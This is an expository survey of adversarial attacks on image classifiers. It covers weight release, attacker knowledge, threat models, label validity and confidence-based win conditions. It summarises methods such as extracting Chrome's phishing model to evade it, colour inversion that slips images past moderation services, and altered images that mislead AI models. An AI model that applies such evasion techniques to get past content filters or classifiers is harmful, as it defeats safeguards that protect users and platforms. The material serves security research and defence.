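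Google later added a neural network that judges a screenshot of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, extracted the 3.05-megabyte model from the browser's memory. Google had stored it in a compact format that doesn't support computing gradients, so they rebuilt it in one that does. The browser also shrinks each screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels before classifying it, so they had to work backwards from the pixels they wanted to a full-size page that would shrink to them.

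All 135 phishing pages in the test got past the network, which had previously caught every one. Preparing a page took an average of 10.7 minutes on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. Finding the adversarial pixels took about a minute and a half, and reversing the shrinking took most of the rest, so preprocessing slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

Other companies have put similar models on users' devices. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) examines Apple's NeuralHash, which uses a neural network to turn each picture into a short binary code, so that similar pictures get similar codes.

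### Ranking what an attacker knows

"White-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to describe all these positions. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, replace them with a set of oracles. An oracle is anything that returns information when queried, and an attacker's knowledge is described by the list of oracles they can use. Five of the oracles concern the model.

| Oracle | What the attacker gets | Limited number of queries? |
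|---|---|---|
| Weights | all the model's parameters | no |
| Scores | the score of every label for a chosen input | yes |
| Labels | the top label for a chosen input | yes |
| Architecture | the exact arrangement of layers | no |
| Possible architectures | a list that includes the right one | no |

One oracle ranks above another if an efficient program can compute the second's answers from the first's. Weights rank above scores because anyone with the weights can run the model. Scores rank above labels because the highest score determines the label. The exact architecture likewise ranks above a list of candidates.

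Fenaux and Kerschbaum separately rank an attacker's knowledge of the training data, the training procedure and the defence. An attacker may know the defence and its settings, the defence alone, or only a list of defences the deployer might use. Publishing the weights gives every attacker the highest-ranked knowledge of the model, but the deployer still has some control over how much attackers know about the defence.

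An attacker who has the weights can also use any attack that needs only labels, so the best attack with weights is at least as good as the best attack with only labels. This ranking doesn't show how much better it is.

Their security game uses these oracles in four steps.

1. The defender trains a model M and sets up a distinguisher D, a test that tries to output 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for ordinary ones. D could be a norm-ball check or a stand-in for a human reviewer.
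2. The attacker has D′, which may be an exact copy of D or only a guess at it. The attacker generates a candidate, tests it with D′, and keeps going until one passes or the candidates begin to repeat.
3. The attacker submits one input. If D flags it, the attacker loses.
4. Otherwise the defender's system labels it. The attacker wins if the label is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the label the attacker chose.

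In the second step, the attacker rehearses the attack in a loop. The loop runs entirely on the attacker's side, so failed attempts carry no penalty. Someone with the weights can run both M and D′ in the loop and test the whole attack before submitting anything. The game has no confidence threshold. To use it for the image-sharing site, the judge would have to treat an answer with confidence below 0.9 as a loss for the attacker, just like an input that D flags.

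### How much the weights add

Fenaux and Kerschbaum also compiled results from recent attack papers, most from 2022 or later. One comparison covers undefended classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It includes transfer attacks, which an attacker prepares on one model and uses against another. The right-hand column below covers only ResNet-50, a widely used network that several of the papers attacked.

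| What the attacker had | Average success of each attack | Success on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Scores | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Other models only (transfer) | 19.1–93.5% | 87.3–95.6% |
| Weights | 97.1–100% | 97.1–98.6% |

Their summary gives 95.56% for one of the attacks that use the weights, which would put the bottom of that range at 96%. Their detailed results give 98.56% for the same attack, and only this figure fits the performance score they calculated from it, so 95.56% is probably a misprint.

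ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ordinary ImageNet photographs without any attack. The advantage formula (P − G)/(1 − G) corrects for this, where P is the attack's success rate and G is the ordinary error rate. With this correction, the best transfer attack scores 0.94 and the attack with labels scores 0.99. Fenaux and Kerschbaum instead subtract the square of the ordinary error rate from the square of the attack's success rate.

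Someone with the weights could also run the attack that uses labels, so that attack's better results in this table must come from differences between the experiments. The attack with labels limited the ℓ₂ size of the change, while the best transfer attack let each value change by at most 10 of 256 brightness levels. Another transfer attack could replace 1,024 pixels completely. The papers also attacked different models, sometimes only one or two, and several didn't report ordinary error rates.

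Even so, the results make it fairly clear that a determined attacker can probably fool a classifier with no defences, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. For such a classifier, publishing them mostly reduces the effort the attack takes and the chance that anyone notices it. The success rates don't reflect the number of queries an attack needed, which is what matters to a site that logs its uploads.

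Withholding the weights may also achieve little if the developer publishes everything else. The successful transfer attackers usually knew the training data and procedure, so they could train good substitutes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, transfer attacks succeeded 87 to 93% of the time when the attacker had the training data or data like it. An attack that used unrelated data succeeded 47% of the time, though against a different model.

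The weights probably matter more when the developer has worked hard on a defence. On CIFAR-10, one transfer attack caused a 21.6% error rate in a classifier trained on adversarial inputs. Its ordinary error rate was 12.9%, so the attacker's advantage was 0.10. An attack that used the weights caused a 47.0% error rate in another classifier with similar training and an ordinary error rate of 15.1%, an advantage of 0.38. The models and attacks both differ, so the gap is only suggestive. But if it is real, the most careful developers lose more protection by publishing than careless ones, who had little to begin with.

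### Publishing something less than the weights

Some developers want users to be able to run a model without being able to read its weights. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines what it would mean for this to work. In its framework, a developer trains weights W, transforms them into a public version W′, and gives users a procedure for running W′. The scheme is correct if W′ and W give the same outputs within a small tolerance.

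Three games have been proposed for testing the security of schemes that publish a version W′ in place of the original weights W. In the weight-recovery game, the adversary receives W′ and tries to reconstruct W. In the efficient-inference game, the adversary tries to get the right output with less computation than the official procedure needs, because some schemes deliberately slow down the public version. In the indistinguishability game, the adversary sees two sets of original weights and one public version, and tries to tell which set it came from. Under some assumptions, a scheme that is secure in either of the last two games is also secure against weight recovery. TaylorMLP, a scheme that publishes the coefficients of a mathematical approximation in place of the weights, failed the weight-recovery game when Yang and colleagues extracted the original parameters.

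A scheme that passed all three would protect the developer's property but not the deployers. Correctness requires W′ to give the same answers as W, so anyone who downloads W′ can still make unlimited private trials. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's terms, the attacker would have the scores oracle without its query limit. Slowing the model down would not help much either. TaylorMLP is designed to run up to eight times slower than the original, and a slowdown of that size would have added about ten minutes to the time Miao and colleagues spent on each phishing page.

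### Fine-tuned descendants

Many deployers fine-tune a public model, which means training it further on their own data. Their attackers have the public model's weights but not the fine-tuned model's. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) offers a precise way to describe this situation.

Their security game lists the adversary's powers as flags in a set called ATK. The see_model flag lets the adversary see the trained model, and black_box allows queries. Two other flags let the adversary interfere with the training data or with the material that accompanies a request. The developer trains the model in several rounds, the adversary chooses an input, and the adversary wins if the system's answer fails a validity test. For the image-sharing site, the test would accept any correct label and any answer below the threshold.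 The adversary's advantage is the success rate minus the rate of invalid answers without an attack. By this simpler formula, the attacker who succeeded with 40 in 100 prohibited images has an advantage of 0.38 instead of 0.39.

The see_model flag has a separate setting for each round of training. If the first round produces the public model and the second is the deployer's private fine-tuning, the flag is on for the first round and off for the second. For an ordinary release with no fine-tuning, the flag is on for the final round.

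*SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which concerns models that classify recordings of brain activity, expresses the risk to a descendant as

R(x, y) = E(F, G(x, y; f₀, D), y)

G uses the public model f₀ and some reference data D to turn the source x into an adversarial input. E is 1 if the private model F then gives that input a label other than the correct label y, and 0 if it gives y. *SW-ProxyCE* finds that keeping fine-tuned weights private doesn't necessarily stop such an attack. Many models can be fine-tuned from one public model, so a single weakness may affect deployers who have no connection to one another.

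Attackers who have the published weights may not know what task a model built from them performs. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes that attackers can download a public encoder, a network that turns inputs into features for a later classifier, but have no access to the tasks that deployers use it for. The attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the label the attacker chose. This is a demanding test for a classifier with 1,000 labels, but with two labels any wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes a defender who can't change how the encoder was first trained but has full control of the fine-tuning and can alter the architecture.

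Mamede and colleagues provide the most detailed recent measurements of transfer. They trained 60 detectors of deepfakes (faces altered or generated by computer), one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of initial training and five sets of fine-tuning data. For each detector, they altered 2,000 fake pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, then tested the altered pictures on the other 59 detectors. They counted an attack as successful if a detector that had caught the original fake called the altered version authentic.

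AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, succeeded in 7.2% of attempts on average, and the attack that allows for random rotations and shifts succeeded in 19.5%. Similar detectors were much easier targets. AutoAttack's success rate was 22 percentage points higher when both detectors had the same architecture. The other attack's success rate was 21 points higher when they had the same kind of initial training and 19 points higher when they shared fine-tuning data. A descendant has its parent's initial training and usually its architecture, so it is probably more vulnerable than the averages suggest. But this evidence is indirect, because two detectors can have the same kind of initial training without starting from the same weights.

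The highest success rate for dissimilar models is 64.5%. Mamede and colleagues excluded every substitute that shared the target's architecture or all of its fine-tuning data, then counted a success if any other substitute produced a picture that worked. Using two attacks with each of the 30 or 40 remaining substitutes gave 60 to 80 versions of each picture. An attacker who couldn't tell which version would work might have to submit them all. A site that closes accounts after a few failures would therefore keep most attackers well below 64.5%.

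*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports altered images that mislead production AI models, including Grok 4.2. It suggests that the images work across models because they carry the meaning of the target concept. One, for example, contains a visible figure that resembles Elon Musk holding a cigarette. According to the paper, the images should work on any model that represents images in much the same way as CLIP, a public model that matches pictures to text. If so, withholding a classifier's weights gives less protection when similar models are already public.

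### Finding faults and repairing them

Supporters of open release argue that it helps defenders, because more researchers can inspect a model and find its faults. Zhang doubts that this outweighs the help to attackers, who need only one method to work, while defenders must guard against all of them. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts tended to think open models would favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

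The phishing filter offers evidence both for and against publishing weights. Two groups of outside researchers found serious faults because they had a copy of the classifier, and Miao and colleagues then tested repairs. When they retrained the network on 50 of their altered pages, it caught all of the other 85. Filtering noise out of the screenshots caught 92 of all 135 altered pages.

These tests favoured the defender, because the researchers had prepared the pages for the old classifier rather than the retrained one. Once Google put a retrained network in the browser, attackers could extract it and prepare new pages for it. Miao and colleagues accept that new attacks will follow new defences, and they recommend updating the weights regularly.

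Regular updates are easier for Google than for most developers of released classifiers. Chrome fetches new versions of the phishing model automatically, so Google can replace nearly every copy that protects a user, even though attackers keep the old ones. Yet Miao and colleagues found in 2023 that the evasion method from 2016 still worked on the phishing filter's rule-based part. When deployers have to install a fix themselves, the new version may help attackers, who can compare it with the old one to see what changed and then look for deployers who haven't updated.

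Outside inspection is most useful before publication, when the developer can still fix every copy of the classifier. A developer could give the weights to a small group of researchers and fix the flaws they find before publishing the model.

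## Which inputs the attacker may submit

An attacker with a private copy of a classifier can try any input on it, but only some inputs would be useful in a real attack. Someone who pirates a boxing match has to show viewers that match, while a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. The security game represents the allowed inputs as a set A, written A(x) when the attack starts from an existing input x. If the attacker does not need a starting input, it is simpler to use a validity test V(x′), which equals 1 for allowed inputs and 0 for all others.

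### Five sets of rules

Gilmer and colleagues describe five sets of rules, which differ in who chooses the starting input and what the finished input must look like to a person.

| Rule set | Who chooses the starting point | Allowed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | the challenger, at random | A(x) = {x′ : a person cannot tell x′ from x} |
| Content-preserving perturbation | the challenger, at random | A(x) = {x′ : x′ clearly has the same content as x} |
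| Non-suspicious input | the attacker | V(x′) = 1 if a person would take x′ for a real input |
| Content-constrained input | the attacker | V(x′) = 1 if x′ carries the required content |
| Unconstrained input | the attacker | V(x′) = 1 for every x′ |

Under the indistinguishable rule, the image-sharing site's attacker would receive a randomly chosen prohibited photograph and have to return a copy that nobody could tell from the original. A weaker version of the rule limits how often observers can spot the difference.

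Pirate streaming is an example of content preservation. The pirate can't substitute a different match, but can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. The same rules apply to someone who posts a compromising photograph to harass the person in it, because the picture must still clearly show that person. They also apply at the image site when an owner is determined to publish one particular prohibited photograph.

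The voice assistant is an example of non-suspicious input. An attacker plays a recording that sounds like an ordinary voicemail or advertisement, but the device interprets it as a command to unlock the door. This scenario assumes that someone in the room could become suspicious and that the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. If nobody were listening, the attacker could play any noise. At the image site, the non-suspicious input rule fits an attacker who wants ordinary users to share a harmless picture that the classifier will block, since the picture only has to look like something people post.

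Spam and malware are content-constrained. A spammer can design a message from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement. Malware has to keep working, which can be tested without a human observer. The equivalent attacker on the site is what Gilmer and colleagues call a content troll, who wants a prohibited image to appear, no matter which one. For this attacker, V(x′) is 1 if the site's reviewers would agree that x′ breaks the rules.

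The thief with the stolen phone faces no such test, because nobody is watching when the phone runs face recognition. The thief still has to make a physical object that the camera can see, but that kind of physical limit can apply under any of the five rule sets. At the image site, an attacker who wants to waste reviewers' time is unconstrained and can upload random static that scores close to 0.5. Static is useless to the troll because it doesn't break the site's rules.

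A larger set of allowed inputs never hurts the attacker. Any copy that a person can't tell from x also preserves the content of x, so an attacker who can win under the indistinguishable rule can also win under the content-preserving one. Being free to choose the starting point can help even more. Suppose 5% of prohibited photographs have some recognisable version that the site would publish automatically. Someone who wants to post one particular photograph has a 5% chance of success. A troll willing to post any of 100 unrelated photographs has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance, or more than 99%, that at least one will work.

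### The case against small changes

Under the norm-ball rule, the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε. This rule matches none of the five rule sets exactly. The closest is the indistinguishable perturbation, because a small enough ε hides the change. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences that use the norm-ball rule, but they argue that it has little to do with security.

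"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" begins its argument with a search that found no compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. Subtlety often helps an attacker, who may escape detection for longer or deny the attack more easily. But an attacker who fails with a hidden change can usually try a visible one or start from another image.

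Even if some attacker did need to hide the change, a norm would measure visibility badly. Shifting a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, one pixel to the left turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. No change could be larger under any of the usual norms, yet a viewer would hardly notice it. A change with a small norm can also be obvious. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and found that random noise of the same ℓ₂ size was imperceptible when added to the original.

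A better measure of distance would be very hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all the inputs that share its true label than to any input that doesn't. Building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with such a distance and one labelled example of each class could label a new input correctly by finding the nearest example.

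Gilmer and colleagues also point out that attackers often have easier options. Many papers describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs already get knocked over by accident, so the car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway. Likewise, a driver who wants to avoid speeding fines gains little from a number plate that only software misreads, because a person may then check the photograph. A spray or a retractable cover that makes the plate unreadable would work against both the software and the person.

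Simple edits can get images past moderation services. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) inverted the colours of pornographic images that such services had flagged, which left the content recognisable. Amazon's service no longer flagged 44% of the images, compared with 8% for OpenAI's and 6% for Google's.

An attacker may not need to alter an input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. If the classifier confidently labels 2 in 100 ordinary prohibited images "permitted", an attacker with 100 such images can expect two to pass unaltered. With published weights, the attacker can find those two by running the classifier on their own computer. Many defences against small changes make the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, which helps this attacker.

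In the paper, Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much ordinary errors matter. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Simple gradient attacks reach only a tiny part of the space of possible images, but for most undefended models that part is full of errors.

### What norm balls are good for

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), again including Goodfellow, agree in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the norm ball is a highly limited model of real threats. They defend it partly because it is well defined. If a developer claims that a classifier resists every change up to ε, other people can disprove that more easily than a claim about "suspicious" images. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about Gilmer and colleagues' paper, suggests that researchers like norm-ball rules because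 they fit in one short equation and require no knowledge of any application.

The measurement is difficult because finding the most damaging image in the ball is generally computationally intractable. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

Carlini and colleagues also argue that a classifier that fails inside a norm ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules. This holds if the ball is small enough that every image in B(x, ε) clearly has the content of x. The ball is then a subset of the content-preserving set, so any input that succeeds inside it also succeeds under the wider rules.

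A classifier that resists small changes to an image may still fail on other inputs, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had then broken within its own ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, those at least a short distance from the pen strokes, and left the digit readable. The classifier got every altered image wrong. Drawing a random straight line across the image also caused errors, after a median of six attempts and without using the weights.

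The last defence of the norm ball is that it has uses outside security. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attack that searches for failures may find it. Researchers can also use small changes to measure how far machine vision differs from human vision. Gilmer and colleagues accept these motives. They object when researchers promise security in a paper without describing a real attacker, and neither use justifies doing that.

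### Attacks that need hidden changes

In the false-alarm attack on guard models, the attacker clearly benefits from hiding the changes to the pictures. Shi and colleagues require imperceptible changes because users who noticed tampering would stop sharing the pictures. This seems to be the kind of case that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find in 2018.

But these users never see the original picture, so they can't compare the altered one with it. The altered picture only has to pass for an ordinary photograph, so "non-suspicious input" describes it better than "indistinguishable perturbation". The attacker could start with thousands of landscapes and keep those that work best, or use an obvious vintage filter. The norm ball excludes these options, so the success rates that Shi and colleagues measured probably understate what this attacker could achieve.

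The altered campaign photograph is a better candidate, because the attacker has to use that photograph and supporters already know what it looks like. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes another candidate, in which the owner of a picture adds faint changes so that commercial image-editing services wrongly classify it as forbidden material and refuse to edit it. The starting image is fixed, and the owner wants it to look the same. But only the owner has both versions, and some owners would accept a little visible grain in return for protection.

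*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concedes that simpler methods often work as well as hidden changes, but argues that AI assistants are an exception. A user who asks an assistant about a picture assumes that they both see the same thing, and a visibly altered picture would give the attack away. For an attack to succeed under the paper's threat model, the assistant's response must serve the attacker's goal, and an outside observer must be unable to distinguish the exchange from a reference that the attacker has chosen.

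The reference doesn't have to be the source image, so this condition is more flexible than a norm ball. In a product scam, the picture has to look like a routine listing to anyone who checks it later. In an attack on a content filter, the observer should recognise the forbidden content that the model misses. A validity test therefore has to specify who the observer is. At the image site, the observer would be the audience when a prohibited picture gets through, or the users sharing the picture when a harmless one gets blocked.

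### Inherited and judged labels

The judge in the security game also has to know the true label of whatever the attacker submits. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compare three definitions of a successful attack. If f is the classifier and c(x) is the true label of x, the attacker succeeds when

- f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the classifier's answer has changed;
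- f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer is wrong by the label that x′ inherits from its source; or
- f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer is wrong by the label that x′ itself deserves.

All three give the same result if the classifier is right about x and the change hasn't altered the true label. Most experiments use the label inherited from x because this requires no new labeling. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts it for this reason, noting that researchers usually have no labels for altered inputs.

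A large enough change makes the inherited label false. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5. The attacker can then turn every image into the same plain grey square. A digit classifier has to give that square a single label, so even a perfect classifier will be counted as wrong about the square made from a 3 or the square made from an 8. With the judged label, a perfect classifier is never counted as wrong, because f and c are the same everywhere.

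Invalid wins also occur at the sizes of change researchers normally use. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the most robust classifier of its time on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 then labelled those images. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label or if one person gave it with high confidence.

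By this test, 727 images, or 28% of the attacker's apparent wins, were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong label as the classifier, because the attack had turned the image into a convincing picture of something else. Leaving out all 727 raises the classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The second figure may be slightly too high, since nothing made the attack program look for a valid win once it had found an invalid one. The number of invalid images is also uncertain because there were so few labellers.

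Inherited labels can also hide real errors. In a simple case of the kind that Diochnos and colleagues analyse, each input is a string of 20 random bits. The true label is "yes" if the first two bits are both 1, but the classifier answers "yes" only if all 20 are. Under the inherited label, the attacker must change an average of 7.75 bits to cause an error, because they usually have to turn every 0 into a 1. Under the judged label, the average is about one, because the attacker only has to set the first two bits to 1, which makes the true label "yes" while the classifier still answers "no".

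Tramèr and colleagues produced the same kind of error in handwritten digits. For each digit, their program found the most similar image of a different digit and moved the original towards it within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| Largest change to a pixel | Program changed the true label | Researcher changed the true label |
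|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One experiment used images altered by up to 0.4 to test a classifier whose developers had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of that size could move it from the original label. On the 100 images altered by a program, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the classifier would keep the original label, which may not fit the altered image. If the size limit ε is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, a classifier that answers "3" for every image within that limit must be wrong on some of them.

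### Labels without a source image

When an attacker builds an input from scratch instead of altering a labelled one, a person or panel has to decide its correct label. Tramèr and colleagues model this judge as a labelling oracle, which returns either a label or ⊥, a "garbage" class for inputs that fit no label. The garbage class lets the judge reject static submitted to a digit classifier instead of counting it as a successful attack.

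*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) allows any input that a person can recognise, even an unrealistic one. The researchers trained an image generator to draw a requested digit that a chosen classifier would misclassify. They used the requested digit as a provisional true label and paid workers to check it. For attacks that could aim at any wrong answer, the workers saw the requested digit in 80% of cases, so counting every apparent misclassification as a success would have included many invalid attacks.

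For the image site, how much judging is needed depends on which inputs the attacker may submit. A troll's image is valid only if reviewers call it prohibited, so that decision also determines its true label. Content-preserving changes are harder to judge because they can change the true label. If an image breaks the site's rules only because of a weapon in one corner, and the attacker crops out that corner, the site is right to publish what remains. A judge who used the original image's label would wrongly record a confident error. Non-suspicious inputs also need their labels judged, because a real photograph can be permitted or prohibited.

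### Do robust classifiers categorise as people do?

Training a classifier to resist small changes might also make its categories match people's, which would help against attackers who aren't confined to a norm ball. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four leading classifiers of everyday objects, all trained to resist changes of up to 4 steps on a scale of 255.

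The researchers took the classifiers two at a time and assigned each a different label, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. An evolutionary search then adjusted the settings of an image generator until each classifier gave its assigned label a high probability. The search needed only the classifiers' scores, not their gradients. It produced 1,008 images, three for each combination of the six classifier pairs and 56 ordered label pairs.

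Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each image. They chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority vote of the other participants predicted those choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. Agreement with the classifiers stayed close to 50% even when people were certain or when all ten gave the same answer.

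The four classifiers' scores had to average about 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagreed about the image and so exactly one of them matched each person's choice. The meaningful result is that no classifier did better than its rivals. If one of them had shared people's categories, it could have scored around 86% while the others fell below 50%.

The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because these classifiers played no part in making the images. On average, they agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the classifiers most resistant to small changes agreed more with people.

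The classifiers' robustness scores cover only small neighbourhoods around natural photographs. The images in the study came from outside those neighbourhoods, as a troll's or a spammer's might, so these results don't contradict the scores. The images were also unusually hard, because the search had selected ones on which robust classifiers disagreed, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. Participants also had to pick one of the two labels, and might have rejected some of the stranger images if they could have answered "neither".

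## When a wrong label counts as a win for the attacker

After a judge has accepted an input as valid and settled its true label, the classifier's scores decide who wins. Let V(x′) be the validity test, y the true label of x′, and p_k(x′) the softmax score of label k. The attacker wins the untargeted version of the game if

V(x′) = 1 and p_k(x′) ≥ τ for some label k ≠ y

so any wrong label will do. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses a label t beforehand and wins if

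V(x′) = 1, t ≠ y and p_t(x′) ≥ τ

Every targeted win is also an untargeted win. If τ is above 0.5, at most one label can reach it, because the scores sum to 1. A deployer who sets a lower threshold should also require the wrong label to be the classifier's top label.

### Any wrong label or one in particular

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) lists four goals an attacker might have: to lower the classifier's confidence, to cause any misclassification, to produce an input that gets a chosen label, or to make one specific input get a chosen label. Researchers still use this list. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on classifiers for tabular data, focuses on untargeted attacks. In its example, an attacker changes a borrower's rating from "low-risk" to "medium" or "high-risk" without caring which.

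It is hard to think of an attacker who would want just any wrong label. A loan applicant labeled "high-risk" would want "low-risk" and might gain nothing from "medium". An untargeted success rate counts either label as a win, so it can overstate the danger from this attacker.

With two labels, each image has only one wrong label, so the two versions of the game are the same. A deployer may still care about errors in only one direction. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may worry only about malicious programs that pass as benign. If a test for the image-sharing site combines prohibited and permitted images into one success rate, the deployer can't tell how many of the attacker's wins were missed prohibited images (loss M) and how many were blocked permitted ones (loss B).

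In a win condition, "targeted" refers to the label the attacker wants, but Barreno and colleagues use the word for an attack on one particular image or user, whatever the resulting label. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, keeps their meaning and treats the choice of label as a separate property, called error specificity, to avoid confusion.

### How far ahead the wrong label must be

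For two labels, the win condition depends on one number, the gap g between the logit of the wrong label and the logit of the true one. The wrong label's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is at least τ exactly when

g ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ))

The required gap is 2.20 at a threshold of 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99. Suppose the site uses 0.9 and an attacker alters a prohibited photograph so that "permitted" leads by 0.5. The classifier gives the wrong label with a confidence of only 0.62, so the site sends the picture to a reviewer and the attacker loses. If "permitted" leads by 2.5, the confidence is 0.92 and the site publishes the picture.

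With more labels, the wrong label t has to outweigh all the others combined:

z_t − ln Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j) ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ))

If a classifier has 1,000 labels and the other 999 are tied, the second term adds ln 999, or 6.9, to t's required lead. At a threshold of 0.9, that lead is 9.1.

Many attacks use a simpler test. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, defines a targeted attack as the smallest change that puts the chosen label ahead of every other label by a margin κ. When the scores are logits and there are two labels, setting κ to 2.2 is the same as setting the confidence threshold to 0.9. With 1,000 labels, the two tests can differ greatly because the margin compares the chosen label only with the runner-up. If the other 999 labels are tied, a lead of 2.2 gives a confidence below 1%.

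Recalibrating the classifier can raise the logit gap an attacker needs, but the attacker can still run the same search. Temperature scaling, for example, divides every logit by a constant T, which changes the required gap to T × ln(τ/(1 − τ)). With T = 2 and a threshold of 0.9, the attacker needs a gap of 4.39 instead of 2.20. Dividing by T doesn't change which input is best. If one candidate picture has a gap of 2.5 and another has 3.1, their confidences fall from 0.92 and 0.96 to 0.78 and 0.82, but the second is still the better choice.

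Ordinary pictures also need the larger gap, so coverage falls. If the deployer lowers the threshold to 0.75 to restore coverage, the required gap returns to 2 × ln 3, or 2.20, and the site acts automatically on the same pictures as before the recalibration.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling can occasionally change the order in which pictures rank by confidence. Suppose the wrong label's logit is 3 above both others in one picture, and 2.2 and 10 above them in another. The first picture has the higher confidence at T = 1 (0.91 against 0.90), but the second does at T = 2 (0.75 against 0.69). Such reversals seem to matter little in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studied classifiers that abstain below a threshold, and found that temperature scaling made confidence more accurate on average but did little to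 separate right answers from wrong ones.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues at Google and OpenAI designed a contest that is the most complete attempt to turn this win condition into a public test. They wanted classifiers that never make a confident mistake, and argued that such classifiers would be safer against accidents as well as attackers. For example, a home assistant that misheard a name with high confidence would send a private message to the wrong person, instead of asking for confirmation as it could if its confidence were low.

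A defender would submit a program that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for any picture. The defender could choose any method for deciding when to abstain. To stop defenders from submitting a program that always abstained, the organisers required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures.

Attackers would get the trained model, the code that runs it and the code that trained it. Brown and colleagues required this because they wanted to find models that make no confident mistakes, not just models whose mistakes are hard to find. An attacker could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including a photograph, a computer rendering or a composite. Each team could submit ten pictures a day, which limited the judges' work but did little to restrict attackers with their own copies of the model.

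In the contest described in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), at least three people would judge each picture. A picture counted only if all of them said that it definitely contained one of the two objects, a bird or a bicycle, and definitely didn't contain the other. The object also had to be complete, unobstructed and real or photorealistic, and to fill at least half of the picture. Brown and Olsson excluded pictures such as a bird riding a bicycle because they wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders.

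An attacker would break a defence by getting it to mislabel one valid picture. The first defence to survive 90 days with a prize on offer for breaking it would win half of the prize money. Before paying, the organisers planned to re-examine every picture the judges had rejected, in case one should have counted as a win.

Ninety days without a confident error would be good evidence that the classifier resists attack, but not proof. The strength of that evidence would depend on how many skilled people tried and how much the prize was worth to them. A released classifier also stays available to attackers for much longer than 90 days.

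### The warm-up and what followed

The organisers first ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the contest's public code repository, lists 1,000 pictures with small ℓ∞ changes, 1,000 that were rotated or shifted, and 100 with small ℓ₂ changes. The ℓ∞ changes come from SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's scores, and the ℓ₂ changes come from the boundary attack, which needs only the model's labels.

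The leading entries for birds and bicycles are below. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers at 80% coverage.

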